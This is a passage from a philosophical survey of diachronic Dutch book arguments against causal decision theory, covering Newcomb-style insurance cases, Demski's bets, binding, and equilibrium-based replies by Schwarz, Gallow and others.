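The threshold is below one half because of the $10 in the transparent box. Without it, the certain loss would be $25 and the threshold would be exactly one half, as in Psycho Insurance. The agent's opinion about the debt also depends on what she expects to do. Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable, the figure Spencer uses, and let s be her probability of taking both boxes. Then c = 0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8 × s, which exceeds 0.45 when s is above 43.75%. So CDT can recommend taking both boxes even when she thinks she is somewhat more likely to take only one.

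Spencer counts an agent as diachronically exploited if she takes a sequence of choices that ensures a smaller sum than another sequence open to her would have ensured. An agent can therefore be exploited even if she gains money. The two-boxer in Newcomb Insurance is exploited because she takes a certain $25 when she could have had a certain $75. The one-boxer is not exploited, even though another plan dominates hers, because her plan does not ensure any particular sum.

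Spencer rejects CDT, but he doesn't think this kind of exploitation refutes it. He thinks neither of the choices that lead to the $15 loss is irrational, and compares them to moves in a game between the agent's earlier and later selves. His own argument against CDT concerns which decisions an agent should prefer to face.

### A bet bought and sold back

A simpler way for the bookmaker to try to profit from someone who foreseeably regrets her choices is to sell her something she will regret buying, then charge a small fee to take it back. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that this may fail if she knows about the second offer in advance, because she can then foresee that she would end up with nothing except the fee to pay, so she doesn't buy.

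Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* avoids the problem by making the second offer whether or not the agent accepts the first. His example is the man in Damascus who is trying to avoid Death. As he chooses a city, the man can add a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives. Suppose he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. By his unconditional probabilities, he has a 50% chance of surviving in either one, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and he takes it. Once he has chosen, but before he learns anything else, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He is now almost sure that Death has predicted his choice, so he accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel, and he loses 0.5 on the bets whether he lives or dies.

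Foreseeing the second offer does not help him. If he refuses the first bet, he will still accept the second, and if he survives, he will owe 3 with no winnings from the first bet to cover it. When he chooses, he values that position at 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. Accepting both bets guarantees a loss of only 0.5, so he buys the first bet, for the same reason that the agent in Psycho Insurance presses the button.

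This case assumes less about the agent's beliefs than the two insurance cases do, because it works even if the man isn't evenly divided between the two cities. His unconditional probabilities of surviving in Damascus and in Aleppo add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. CDT recommends the city with the better chance, and the side bet is worth at least 0.5 there. He will then accept the second offer as long as he thinks, after choosing, that his chance of survival is below one in six.

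### When the bets change the choice

Demski wanted a more general result. If a bookmaker can profit wherever an act's causal expected utility differs from its news value, then perhaps the two should never differ. But the man in Damascus is unusually easy to exploit because he might well choose either option. An agent who is nearly certain what she will do is harder to exploit.

Suppose she can take a path on the left, worth 0, or one on the right, worth −10. She will almost certainly go left. The only likely way for her to go right is for a cosmic ray to disrupt her decision, and being hit by one would lower her payoff by another 1,000. The causal expected utility of going right is about −10, but its news value is about −1,010. To exploit this gap, a bookmaker might charge her 1 for a bet that pays 12 if she goes right without being hit. But once she holds that bet, going right is worth about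 12 − 10 = 2, and she will do it on purpose. Going right is then no longer a sign that a cosmic ray has hit her, so the gap disappears.

Demski replied that the bets could be too small to affect her choice of path. Suppose the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million and the chance of her going right for any other reason is one in a billion. Before she deliberates, the bookmaker sells her a bet that pays 2 if a ray hits her and she goes right. It is worth two millionths of a unit to her, and he charges one millionth. While she is deciding, he offers her a tenth of a millionth to promise to pay him 2 in the same event. If she is going left, the event can't happen, so she accepts. She has lost nine tenths of a millionth, and neither bet was nearly large enough to offset the 10 units she would lose by going right.

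The small bets don't affect which path she chooses, but they don't produce a certain loss either. The first bet has value only because a ray might send her right. If the ray also prevents her from making the second deal, she collects 2 and makes a net gain. If the second deal binds her even then, she should have allowed for a one-in-a-million risk of having to pay 2, and a tenth of a millionth was much too low a price. It is also unclear why this is a problem for causalists in particular. An evidential decision theorist would make both trades too, because on the supposition that she goes left, she doesn't go right.

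In 2020 Demski published a revised argument in which the bet pays according to the gap itself. For example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor might think it 50% likely that she will take one box, and so 50% likely that the million is there. For her, U(one box) is $500,000 and V(one box) is $990,000. Before she chooses, the bookmaker offers her a contract that is void if she takes both boxes. If she takes one, she receives $500,000 if the million is there and pays $500,000 if it isn't.

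Conditional on her taking one box, the contract is worth 0.99 × $500,000 − 0.01 × $500,000 = $490,000. She thinks it 50% likely that she will take one box, so she values the contract at $245,000 and gladly buys it for $2. As she makes her choice, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for $1. She now evaluates taking one box using her unconditional probability of 50% for the million, which makes the contract worth nothing if she takes one box, and it is void if she takes both. So she sells it back and has lost $1, whichever act she then chooses.

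People often have good reason to sell a bet at a loss, for instance after bad news. Demski objects that this agent will want to sell no matter what she decides, and that she could have known this when she bought the contract. He concludes that an act's causal and evidential expectations should agree whenever the agent gives the act a probability above zero, but not that EDT is the better theory. Few causalists could accept his conclusion, since an agent who thought she might take one box would then have to value doing so at $990,000.

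Defenders of CDT can instead question where the agent's uncertainty about her own act comes from. The most the bookmaker can charge for such a contract is the probability of the act multiplied by the gap between U and V. A causalist who knows that she will follow CDT is sure that she will take both boxes, so she won't pay anything for a contract that depends on her taking one. Demski grants that his argument doesn't apply to her, but answers that real agents are seldom certain what they will do, and that a theory of rational choice should have good advice for people who are unsure, including those who don't always follow it.

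That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee a loss for every kind of uncertainty. If she is unsure only because she might take one box by accident, the contract's value comes from that possible accident, and the objection to the small bets applies again. If she is unsure because she hasn't finished deliberating, her probability for the million may change before she chooses. In problems where she could settle on either act, a contract based on her earlier probability might then be worth keeping.

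### What the bookmaker has to know

In each of these cases, the agent values a bet differently while she is choosing than she does at other times, and Ahmed holds that this difference makes a guaranteed loss possible. In his own cases and in Damascus, the agent must also regard the predictor as reliable after whichever act she performs.

A causalist might object that the contest is unfair because the predictor knows more about her than she does. Hitchcock holds that the bookmaker in a Dutch book should need no information the agent lacks, and this condition has some support in the wider literature. Rabinowicz (2014) describes pragmatic arguments as showing that someone can be exploited even by a bookmaker who knows no more than she does, an idea he traces to Frank Ramsey.

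But the bookmaker and the predictor can be different people. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer a similar objection to their own Dutch book by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and pass them to a seller who never looks inside. The same arrangement works here. Whoever runs Psycho Insurance collects $0.50 from an agent who presses and bets, whichever prediction was made, so he doesn't need to know the prediction.

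The bookmaker needs to know something about the agent. If he offers Psycho Insurance to someone who thinks the predictor expected her not to press, she will accept the bet, not press the button, and probably win $0.50 from him. In Ahmed's Insurance, a customer who puts the chance of the debt at 20% will take one box and probably win $75. The bookmaker has to know which side of the threshold his customer is on, but she knows this too, because it is a fact about her own opinions. In the Damascus case, he needs to know only that the man follows CDT and trusts Death's predictions. For the revised contract, he needs the agent's values for U and V and her probability of performing the act, all of which she can work out. The arguments therefore satisfy Hitchcock's condition.

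The agent can also foresee the loss, at least in the two insurance cases and in Damascus, but knowing about it doesn't help her. If she could bind herself in advance to refuse the second bet in Psycho Insurance, she could leave the button alone and keep her money. With x at 0.7, she would initially judge that ability worth paying up to $0.50 for.

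## The reply that later choices are not under present control

The agent who loses $0.50 in Psycho Insurance can see from the start that refusing both offers would cost her nothing. Causalists usually reply that she could never choose that plan. While deciding whether to press the button, she can't make herself refuse a bet that she will later want, and by the time she can refuse the bet, she has already made her decision about the button. They conclude that she does the best she can on each occasion, and that a better plan gives her no reason to act differently if she can't bring it about.

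### Committing before the prediction

Causalists use the same idea to explain a simpler change of mind. Suppose that, the day before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes his forecast, someone offers to sell the agent a device that will force her to take one box. She knows that she will take both without it, and the predictor will be 99% reliable either way. Accepting the device is then worth $990,000 to her, and refusing it is worth $11,000, so she should pay up to $979,000 for it. These values are the news values of taking one box and taking both, but they are also causal expected utilities here, because the device would affect the forecast. If the seller offers it again after the forecast, the device can no longer affect what is in the opaque box. It would only stop her from collecting the extra $1,000, so she should refuse it even if it is free.

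Her desires are the same on both days, but she has lost her influence over the prediction. Similarly, someone might pay a great deal for a vaccine before an epidemic and nothing for it once she has caught the disease. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes his prediction before the agent is born. A causalist can never influence that prediction, so she will take both boxes even if she has been able to commit herself all her life.

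This doesn't explain the insurance cases, where the predictor makes his forecast before the agent's first choice, so she can't influence it at either stage. A causalist has to argue instead that the agent never controls both of her acts at once.

### From single acts to sequences

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues against Ahmed's assumption that whatever supports dominance reasoning about single acts also supports it for sequences. He thinks an agent should avoid a dominated act because she should do as well as she can in her situation. When she faces one choice in a sequence, her only options are the acts she can perform now, and she should treat her later acts as she would treat somebody else's.

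Schwarz supports this with the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two prisoners separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Whatever the other does, each prisoner shortens his own sentence by confessing, so both confess and serve five years. Each would have served less time if both had stayed silent, and none if he alone had confessed. But neither prisoner could have brought about either result, so neither has failed to make the best of his situation. He concludes that a could-have-done-better principle for groups is indefensible, and that the principle for sequences has the same flaw.

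The payoffs in Newcomb Insurance fit this comparison. Suppose the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and she takes one box, bets on accuracy and collects $125. Taking both boxes and betting against him would have paid $175. But changing only her first choice would have paid $25, and changing only her bet would have paid $75. She would have had to change both to gain the extra $50, and there was no time at which she could do that.

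For the same reason, Schwarz denies that she regrets her first choice. After taking one box, she might wish that she had taken both, so that she could now bet against the predictor and make $175. But if she had taken both, she would still have bet on accuracy. He also denies that her preferences reverse, provided she knows from the start that she will take one box. She never wants to bet against the predictor after taking one box, because she expects to lose that bet. She does prefer the plan of taking both boxes and betting against him, but she prefers it just as much afterwards. (The myopic agent who adopts this plan and then abandons it does change her mind, but only because she failed to predict her own later choice.)

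Schwarz can now explain why it matters whether the agent makes the two choices together, even if she is certain of the first one and learns nothing by making it. If she makes them together, she controls both, so CDT should compare whole plans, but comparing plans when she makes them in turn would assume control she doesn't have. The causalist has to accept the odd consequence that a person who announces both choices in a single sentence may have to bet differently from someone with the same opinions who decides about the bet a minute later.

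### A game between two selves

Spencer makes the comparison with other people exact by treating Ahmed's Insurance as a game between two time-slices of the agent. The earlier self chooses how many boxes to take, and the later self chooses the bet. Both want to maximise causal expected utility and care only about how much money the agent ends up with.

Spencer supposes that the earlier self thinks it 50% likely that the opaque box holds the $50 debt. The predictor is 90% reliable whichever choice she makes, and the later self conditionalises on that choice. She therefore thinks the debt 10% likely after taking one box and 90% likely after taking both. Each plan now has two values. Taking one box and betting on accuracy pays $75 if there is no debt and loses $125 if there is, so its values are:

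Earlier self: 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125 = −$25

Later self: 0.9 × $75 − 0.1 × $125 = $55

Here are the values of all four plans, with the earlier self's first:

| | Bet on accuracy | Bet against |
|---|---|---|
| One box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Two boxes | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

The earlier and later selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the later self does, the earlier self does better by taking both boxes, which raises her value from −$25 to −$15 if the later self bets on accuracy and from $25 to $35 if she bets against it. Whatever the earlier self did, the later self does better by betting on accuracy, which raises her value from $25 to $55 if the earlier self took one box and from −$45 to −$15 if she took both. So they take both boxes, bet on accuracy and lose $15 for certain. Both would have preferred to take one box and bet against the predictor, which guarantees a gain of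 $25.

Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on c, the probability the earlier self gives to the debt. Taking both boxes is better for her if the later self bets on accuracy and c is above 0.45, or if the later self makes the opposite bet and c is below 0.55. It is therefore her dominant act, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, only when c is between 0.45 and 0.55. Above 0.55 she has no dominant act, but she can still predict that the later self will bet on accuracy, and her best response is still to take both boxes. So whenever c is above 0.45, the certain loss is the only outcome in which each self responds best to the other.

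This is why Spencer, though he rejects CDT, finds neither choice irrational. He thinks any sane decision theory would recommend the bet on accuracy at the second stage, since the agent is by then 90% sure that the predictor was right. At the first stage she knows this bet is coming, and $15 is less than the $25 she would expect to lose by taking one box. In his view a whole sequence of choices is never one of an agent's options, so there is no further choice to criticise. He doesn't extend this excuse to his own counterexample to CDT, in which the two selves agree about which plans are better. The excuse also doesn't apply to Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, which involves only one choice.

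### Agents who cannot bind themselves

The agent would avoid the certain loss if she could commit in advance to betting against the predictor, so some philosophers blame the loss on her inability to commit. The best-known defence of this view is *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004).

Their main example is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers soon end. She may keep any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. In Meacham's version, each piece is half the size of the one before, the whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility, and expulsion is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking the present one gives her more apple and makes no difference to whether she stays. If she is sure that her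 present choice won't influence her later ones, she should take it. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9, though refusing every piece would have given her 0.

Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help Eve, because she will then have good reason to take one more. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to a series of advisors in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others recommend, so he should recommend taking piece 37. An evidential decision theorist might tell him to refuse it because similar advisors would then probably refuse theirs, but Arntzenius and colleagues, as causalists, reject this reasoning. In their view, Eve is unlucky that she can't bind herself, but she has done nothing irrational. They deny that there are further norms for whole sequences of decisions,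 because people face decisions one at a time and could not be motivated by such norms.

This excuse applies only to agents who cannot influence their later choices. Arntzenius and colleagues also describe Fred, who wins a prize if he says "1" on infinitely many occasions. A single answer makes no difference to whether he wins, so he is indifferent on each occasion, and he says "0" every time. If he could have formed an intention at the start that would have made him more likely to say "1" later, he was irrational not to form it.

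Their paper concerns infinitely many choices, but Psycho Insurance involves only two. Excusing the causalist there requires a more general claim, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle. It states that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham reports that the three confirmed in correspondence that they hold this position.

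Meacham finds it implausible that a decision theory's bad results should be excused whenever agents who can bind themselves would avoid them. The ability to bind herself in effect gives an agent an extra option that leads straight to the end of a plan. This creates a different decision problem, and good advice there doesn't excuse bad advice in the original. Omniscience would be useful too, but nobody would ignore a theory's bad results for agents who lack it. A weaker principle seems right to him: if no decision rule could avoid a result without binding, the result shouldn't count against any particular rule. But he argues that some rules do avoid the disaster in Satan's Apple without binding. One is his own cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the outset, judged by her initial opinions. She needs no prior plan or special willpower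 to follow it.

It is less clear that his rule helps in Ahmed's Insurance. Suppose the agent could never have influenced the prediction and initially thinks the debt 50% likely. The causal version of the rule then selects the plan worth most to the earlier self, which is to take both boxes and bet against the predictor. She avoids a sure loss, but people who carry out this plan will lose $45 on average if the predictor is 90% reliable about them, and many would rather lose $15. Meacham concedes that his rules can give strange advice. Under them, an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best plan is to go and not drink, even if she expects to drink once there.

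Relying on the Binding Principle would also be awkward for causalists. Gibbard and Harper answered "Why ain'cha rich?" with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Evidential decision theorists take both boxes there, whatever they see, and they usually find only the $1,000. But an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself before looking would commit to one box and probably get the million. By the Binding Principle, then, her poverty does not count against EDT. If the predictor made his forecast before a causalist was born, however, she would take both boxes even if she could bind herself, so causalists cannot use the principle to excuse her poverty.

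Even for a causalist, the power to bind oneself isn't always worth having. Schwarz modifies Newcomb Insurance by letting the agent toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee her decision but not how the coin will land. Under best-equilibrium CDT, if she chooses step by step, she takes one box, bets that the prediction was accurate and gets $125. If she could fix both choices together, the only plan she could rationally settle on would be to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which is worth $75. Having the power to choose a whole plan would be a sign that the predictor had probably left her less money.

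### Whether the reply excuses too much

Gallow endorses the control reply and compares the causalist's losses to a tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal. But Gallow acknowledges that philosophers who accept the reply must formulate diachronic Dutch book arguments much more carefully.

The difficulty is that the same reply could be made to Lewis's argument for conditionalisation. The woman who plans to lower her probability that the match is off from 80% to 60% if she sees rain could also say that she does her best each time. She can't control tonight what price she will accept tomorrow, and by then she can't undo tonight's bets. And two people can be sure to lose money between them without either being at fault. If a wife thinks rain 80% likely and her husband thinks it 60% likely, a bookmaker can sell her a $100 bet on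 rain for $80, buy the same bet from him for $60, and keep $20.

A causalist can still criticise the woman without relying on the loss. Tonight she thinks that rain would make it 80% likely that the match is off, so by her current opinions her planned 60% would be a mistake. This conflict exists before she makes any bets. The agent in Ahmed's Insurance has no such conflict. Before she chooses, she already thinks the debt 90% likely given that she takes both boxes, and she adopts that figure once she has taken them. A causalist can therefore keep Lewis's conclusion, but must treat the guaranteed loss as a symptom of a fault that can be identified without it.

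Dutch book arguments for the basic rules of probability are less vulnerable to this reply. Suppose someone thinks rain is 60% likely and dry weather is also 60% likely. She will pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains and $60 for a bet that returns $100 if it stays dry, so she spends $120 to receive $100. If a bookmaker offers both bets at once, she controls both purchases and can't say that one of them was a later choice outside her control. If he offers them a minute apart, she might say this, but she still holds two opinions at the same time that can't both be right.

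Philosophers had reasons to be selective about diachronic Dutch books even before they applied them to CDT. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires an agent's present opinions to agree with the opinions she expects to have later. A man who knows that he will be drunk and overconfident about his driving by midnight should not share that confidence now, yet there is a diachronic Dutch book argument against violating the principle. *Diachronic Dutch Books* asks whether this should make us distrust all such arguments, including Lewis's. Rachael Briggs has proposed a test for separating the good arguments from the bad. Satan's Apple poses a similar problem for money pumps, which are series of trades that drain an agent of money although she prefers to make each one. According to *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, if binding and similar solutions fail, such examples show that money-pump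 arguments are invalid.

### Selves with the same aims

The comparison with separate agents is still imperfect. Each prisoner wants to shorten his own sentence, even at the other's expense, whereas the two selves in Ahmed's Insurance want the same person to have more money, and neither can gain at the other's expense. In that respect they are more like Eve's advisors. They disagree only about how likely each outcome is, so they assign the same value to any plan with a certain payoff.

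People with a common aim who disagree about the odds can often reach agreement by sharing what they know. The earlier and later selves have nothing to share, because the later self remembers everything the earlier one knew and has learned only which boxes she took. The earlier self could already work out what she would believe after each choice.

The earlier and later selves disagree because they use different probabilities to evaluate the same plan. The later self has conditionalised on the first choice, so her figures are the plans' news values. If the earlier self also used news values, both would rank the plans in the same order, and together they would take one box and bet on accuracy. Critics can therefore fairly object that the causalist's own theory creates the conflict she uses to excuse her loss, because it requires the earlier self to ignore the evidence her choice would give about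 the prediction. She can defend this requirement as she does in Newcomb's problem, but that won't persuade anyone who already doubts her view of that problem.

Another response is to deny that a person is a series of separate agents. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, finds that decision theory's usual account of weakness of will has no role for an agent who extends over time. On that account, a present self can control a future self only by changing the future self's incentives or options. Gold applies theories of team reasoning, in which members of a group ask what they should do together, to the selves of a single person.

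In Ahmed's Insurance, the selves couldn't settle what to do by reasoning as a team alone. The earlier self's favourite plan is to take both boxes and bet against the predictor, while the later self's is to take one box and bet on the predictor's accuracy. The only plan that both prefer to the certain loss is to take one box and bet against the predictor. To complete it, the later self would have to accept a certain $25 when she values the bet on accuracy at $55. Theories that make earlier plans binding can require her to do this, but a causalist who evaluates each act by its effects will bet on accuracy.

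## The reply from equilibrium, and when a plan can be carried out

Causalists who blame the agent's lack of control over her later choices accept the critics' account of what she will do. Other causalists dispute that account. In Psycho Insurance, the agent pressed the button because she thought it 70% likely that the predictor expected her to. But that figure depends on how likely she thinks she is to press, which should change as she makes up her mind. On this view, the critics should have applied CDT to the beliefs she has when she finishes deliberating.

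### Beliefs that follow the decision

Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* gives a simple example in which deliberation changes what an agent should do. She may open a black box or a white one. If a nearly perfect predictor expected her to open the black box, he put $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white one. If he expected her to open the white box, he put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. Suppose she starts out thinking the two predictions equally likely. The white box is then worth about $500,000 to her and the black box $501. But the more inclined she is to open the white box, the more confident she should be that he expected this. If she were certain that he did, the white box would be worth $1 to her and the black box $1,000.

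Brian Skyrms developed the best-known account of how such a process should end. He drew on Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out a simple rule based on Skyrms's work. While one act has the higher expected utility, the agent's probability of performing it rises at a rate proportional to its advantage. Each change is new evidence about the prediction, so she recalculates and adjusts again. Huttegger applies the rule to news values, but a causalist can apply it to U. In the example of the two boxes, she stops when she thinks it about 99.9% likely that she will open the white box, because both boxes are then worth about $999 to her.

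Two other philosophers have given reasons for judging acts at such a point. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision, and proposes a "deliberational" decision theory to prevent this. According to Huttegger, James Joyce holds that a fully rational decision uses all the information available to the agent, including what she learns by deliberating.

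Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, defines the resulting equilibrium as a state in which every act the agent thinks she might perform has the same expected utility, and no act she has ruled out has a higher one. If she is certain to perform a particular act, this just means that the act is ratifiable. Gallow also explains why many philosophers want advice that is more stable than advice based on the agent's current beliefs. He imagines a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria by stopping one of two Roman generals. She knows that the library burned, so whichever general she stops, the other one must have had the order. While she expects to stop the general on the right, CDT permits her to stop the one on the left, but the permission ends as soon as she acts on it.

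It is debatable whether any causalist has held the view that equilibrium theorists reject. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, says he knows of nobody who thinks an agent may act on her initial beliefs after learning that another act is sure to be better. Gallow replied that orthodox CDT, which Brad Armendt defends, permits an act at a given time if it has the highest U at that time. Schwarz accepted this description but added that what an agent may do at a given time matters in practice only if she chooses then.

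Theorists disagree about what an agent should do when a problem has several equilibria. According to Gallow, the advice of Skyrms's and Joyce's theories depends on the agent's initial inclinations, whereas Arntzenius permits only acts that belong to one of the best equilibria. Schwarz draws a similar distinction among theories that require a choice to be ratifiable. Permissive CDT allows any ratifiable option, while best-equilibrium CDT, which he favours, allows only the one with the highest expected utility on the assumption that the agent chooses it.

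### Newcomb Insurance at equilibrium

In Newcomb Insurance, the agent takes one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds three equilibria at the first choice. Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is certain to foresee what she does:

- If she decides to take one box, she expects $125. Taking both would have given her $25.
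- If she decides to take both, she expects $25. Taking one would have cost her $75.
- If she stays evenly undecided, she has an equal chance of ending up with $125 or $25, so her position is worth $75. While she thinks both predictions equally likely, choosing either option outright is worth only $25.

She may decide either way under permissive CDT, but she should take one box under best-equilibrium CDT. Under the simple rule of deliberation, she stays undecided only if she starts exactly undecided.

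This doesn't answer Ahmed's original complaint, since the agent still completes a dominated plan. But it changes what CDT recommends when she chooses among whole plans. Ahmed assumed she would then choose a plan that ends with a bet against the predictor. Neither such plan is ratifiable, because if she is sure she will follow one, the other looks better. The plans that end with a bet on accuracy are causally dominated, so they aren't ratifiable either. She therefore can't rationally choose any plan and has to remain undecided.

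Which plans she is undecided between depends on what the predictor can foresee. Schwarz treats indecision as a mental state that eventually causes one act or another, as if by chance. Suppose first that the predictor can foresee her indecision but can only guess how many boxes she will take. She is then in equilibrium if she is evenly divided between the two plans that end with a bet against him. Her four equally likely payoffs are $75, $75, $175 and −$25, which average $75, and no single plan is worth more. If she faces the choices in turn and remains undecided at the first, she will also bet against him at the second, because he was only guessing. So one of the three equilibria at the first choice corresponds to the equilibrium among plans, though best-equilibrium CDT doesn't select it.

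Suppose that the predictor also foresees how her indecision will end. A bet against him is then sure to lose. If she is undecided between the same two plans, she will end up with either $75 or −$25, so her position is worth $25. But since she thinks both predictions equally likely, she values each of those plans at $75, which gives her a reason to stop being undecided. Schwarz finds that the only equilibrium in this version is even indecision between the two plans that end with a bet on accuracy. They pay $125 and $25, so this state is worth $75, and she bets the same way whether she chooses among plans or makes the choices one at a time.

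The match is fragile, because the state of indecision is an equilibrium only because it is worth exactly $75, the amount "One box, bet against" is certain to pay. If the predictor is 95% reliable about how her indecision will end, being undecided is worth $70, and she would do better to take the certain $75. But that plan isn't ratifiable, and no other mixture of plans does better, so the problem then has no equilibrium.

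### Avoiding the certain loss

The equilibrium reply is stronger in Psycho Insurance, which has the same structure as Newcomb Insurance but can end in a certain loss. The first choice has three equilibria: leaving the button alone (worth $0.50), pressing it (worth −$0.50), and staying undecided (worth $0). An agent who follows best-equilibrium CDT leaves the button alone and then bets, as she would under EDT, so she never accepts a certain loss.

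This is why Schwarz is not troubled by an agent who starts out 70% confident that the predictor expected her to press the button. As she becomes convinced that she should not press it, that confidence should fall almost to zero.

But deliberation alone won't convince her. At 70%, pressing looks better. Under the simple rule, she then becomes more inclined to press, which makes her more confident that the predictor expected it, which makes pressing look better still. She ends up sure that she will press and lose $0.50. To avoid this, she has to compare the possible end points of her deliberation and choose the best one instead of just following the simple rule.

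A causalist may wonder what entitles her to do this. The end points differ in value because each would be evidence of a different prediction, and an option's value on the assumption that she chooses it is its news value. Best-equilibrium CDT still differs from EDT because it considers only ratifiable options, so it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But in choosing among ratifiable options, she counts good news about the prediction in an option's favour, which causalists say she shouldn't do when choosing between one box and two. Schwarz's version avoids the loss in Psycho Insurance, which he takes as a reason to prefer it to permissive CDT, but a critic could take it as a reason to give news value a larger role.

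Permissive CDT seems to let her press the button and lose $0.50, but Schwarz's doubts about what an agent would believe after an unexpected act apply here too. If she had been sure she would press the button but then left it alone, she might still think the predictor expected her to press. She would then refuse the bet and keep her money, so pressing would not be ratifiable.

He supports this view of her beliefs with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer is sure that the opaque box is empty, and she enjoys discovering that she was wrong, an experience she values at $2,000. If taking only the opaque box would have made her confident that it held a million, she would have had the pleasure of finding it empty. That pleasure is worth more than the $1,000 in the other box, so she could no longer rationally take both. It is more plausible that she would still have known the box was empty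 and would not have been surprised.

If this is right, though, leaving the button alone isn't ratifiable either, because an agent who was sure she would leave it alone would expect to gain $1 instead of $0.50 by pressing it and refusing the bet. So the argument that protects permissive CDT from the certain loss also removes the equilibrium by which best-equilibrium CDT avoids it. As in Newcomb Insurance, the causalist can keep that equilibrium by assuming the agent would conditionalise on whatever she did, but permissive CDT then allows the certain loss.

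Schwarz notes that the same difficulty affects sophisticated choice in general, and also arguments in game theory that work backward from the last move. These arguments assume that a player will be rational at the end of a game, even when she could have got there only by making an irrational move.

### When a plan can be carried out

One might expect a plan that is worth choosing to be worth carrying out as well. Schwarz separates several principles that this could mean. He considers only ideally rational agents whose basic desires don't change and who learn nothing relevant about the world between their choices. A plan is choosable if an agent offered a direct choice among all the plans could rationally choose it. The two versions of CDT compare as follows:

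| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| If a plan is choosable, the agent can rationally choose each act in it when the time comes | Holds, apart from some unusual cases | Fails |
| If a plan is choosable and the agent has completed part of it, the rest is still choosable | Holds | Fails |
| If a plan has the highest causal expected utility, each act in it has the highest when the time comes | Fails | Fails |

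Causalists have little reason to regret that the last principle fails, because the myopic agent's plan in Newcomb Insurance was best only while she didn't expect to follow it. A ratifiable plan is a fairer test, and Schwarz proves that the rest of such a plan is ratifiable at every later stage.

The proof is easiest to follow for a plan with two acts, A₁ and then A₂. Let U* be causal expected utility calculated from the beliefs she would have if she were sure of following this plan. Since the plan is ratifiable, it does at least as well as one that begins in the same way and ends with some other act B₂:

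U*(A₁ & A₂) ≥ U*(A₁ & B₂)

Schwarz makes two assumptions about how she evaluates an act by supposing that she performs it. One is that supposing a different later act does not change her earlier ones. If she is sure that she does A₁ and then supposes that she does B₂, she still supposes that she has done A₁. The other is that when supposing one thing already makes a second thing certain, supposing both together makes no difference. It follows that B₂ has the same value for her as A₁ and B₂ together, and that A₂ has the same value as A₁ and A₂ together. Substituting these into the inequality gives:

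U*(A₂) ≥ U*(B₂)

So A₂ is at least as good as any alternative. For a longer plan, A₂ stands for all the acts that remain.

When the agent reaches the second choice, she has conditionalised on A₁. If she is also sure that she will do A₂, she has the same beliefs as someone who was sure of the whole plan from the start, so A₂ is ratifiable. On permissive CDT, any ratifiable option is choosable, so the rest of a choosable plan always remains choosable.

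To show that the agent can also choose each act separately, Schwarz needs two further assumptions. The first is that she knows what she would go on to do after any act she might perform now. The second is that if she is certain that she will follow her plan, she is also certain that she would complete it if she took the next step. He can then treat each act as the beginning of a definite series of acts, to which the proof applies.

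An example in *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* shows what can go wrong if she doesn't know what she would do. Behind a door on the left is a transparent box containing $7. Behind a door on the right are a black box and a white box, and anyone who goes in must take one of them. A psychologist has worked out which box the agent would take on the right, and has put $10 in it and nothing in the other. The agent has no idea which one she would take.

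Suppose she is sure that she will go left. The plans "go right and take the black box" and "go right and take the white box" are each worth $5 to her, because she thinks each box is 50% likely to hold the money. Her plan to go left is worth $7, so it is ratifiable. But if she simply went right, she would take whichever box the psychologist expected her to take, and would almost certainly get $10. Permissive CDT therefore allows a plan whose first step she shouldn't take. The problem disappears if "go right", with no box specified, counts as a plan of its own.

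### When more control is bad news

Best-equilibrium CDT violates both principles about choosable plans, even when the agent can work out what she would do. Schwarz's counterexample to the principle about the rest of a plan is Two Buttons. The agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another, and she is certain that the predictor has foreseen both decisions.

| Plan | Predictor expected only the first button | Predictor expected anything else |
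|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

Only the plan to press both buttons is ratifiable. If she is sure she will press only the first button, pressing neither would pay $15 instead of $12. If she is sure she will press only the second, or neither, pressing both would pay $10 instead of nothing.

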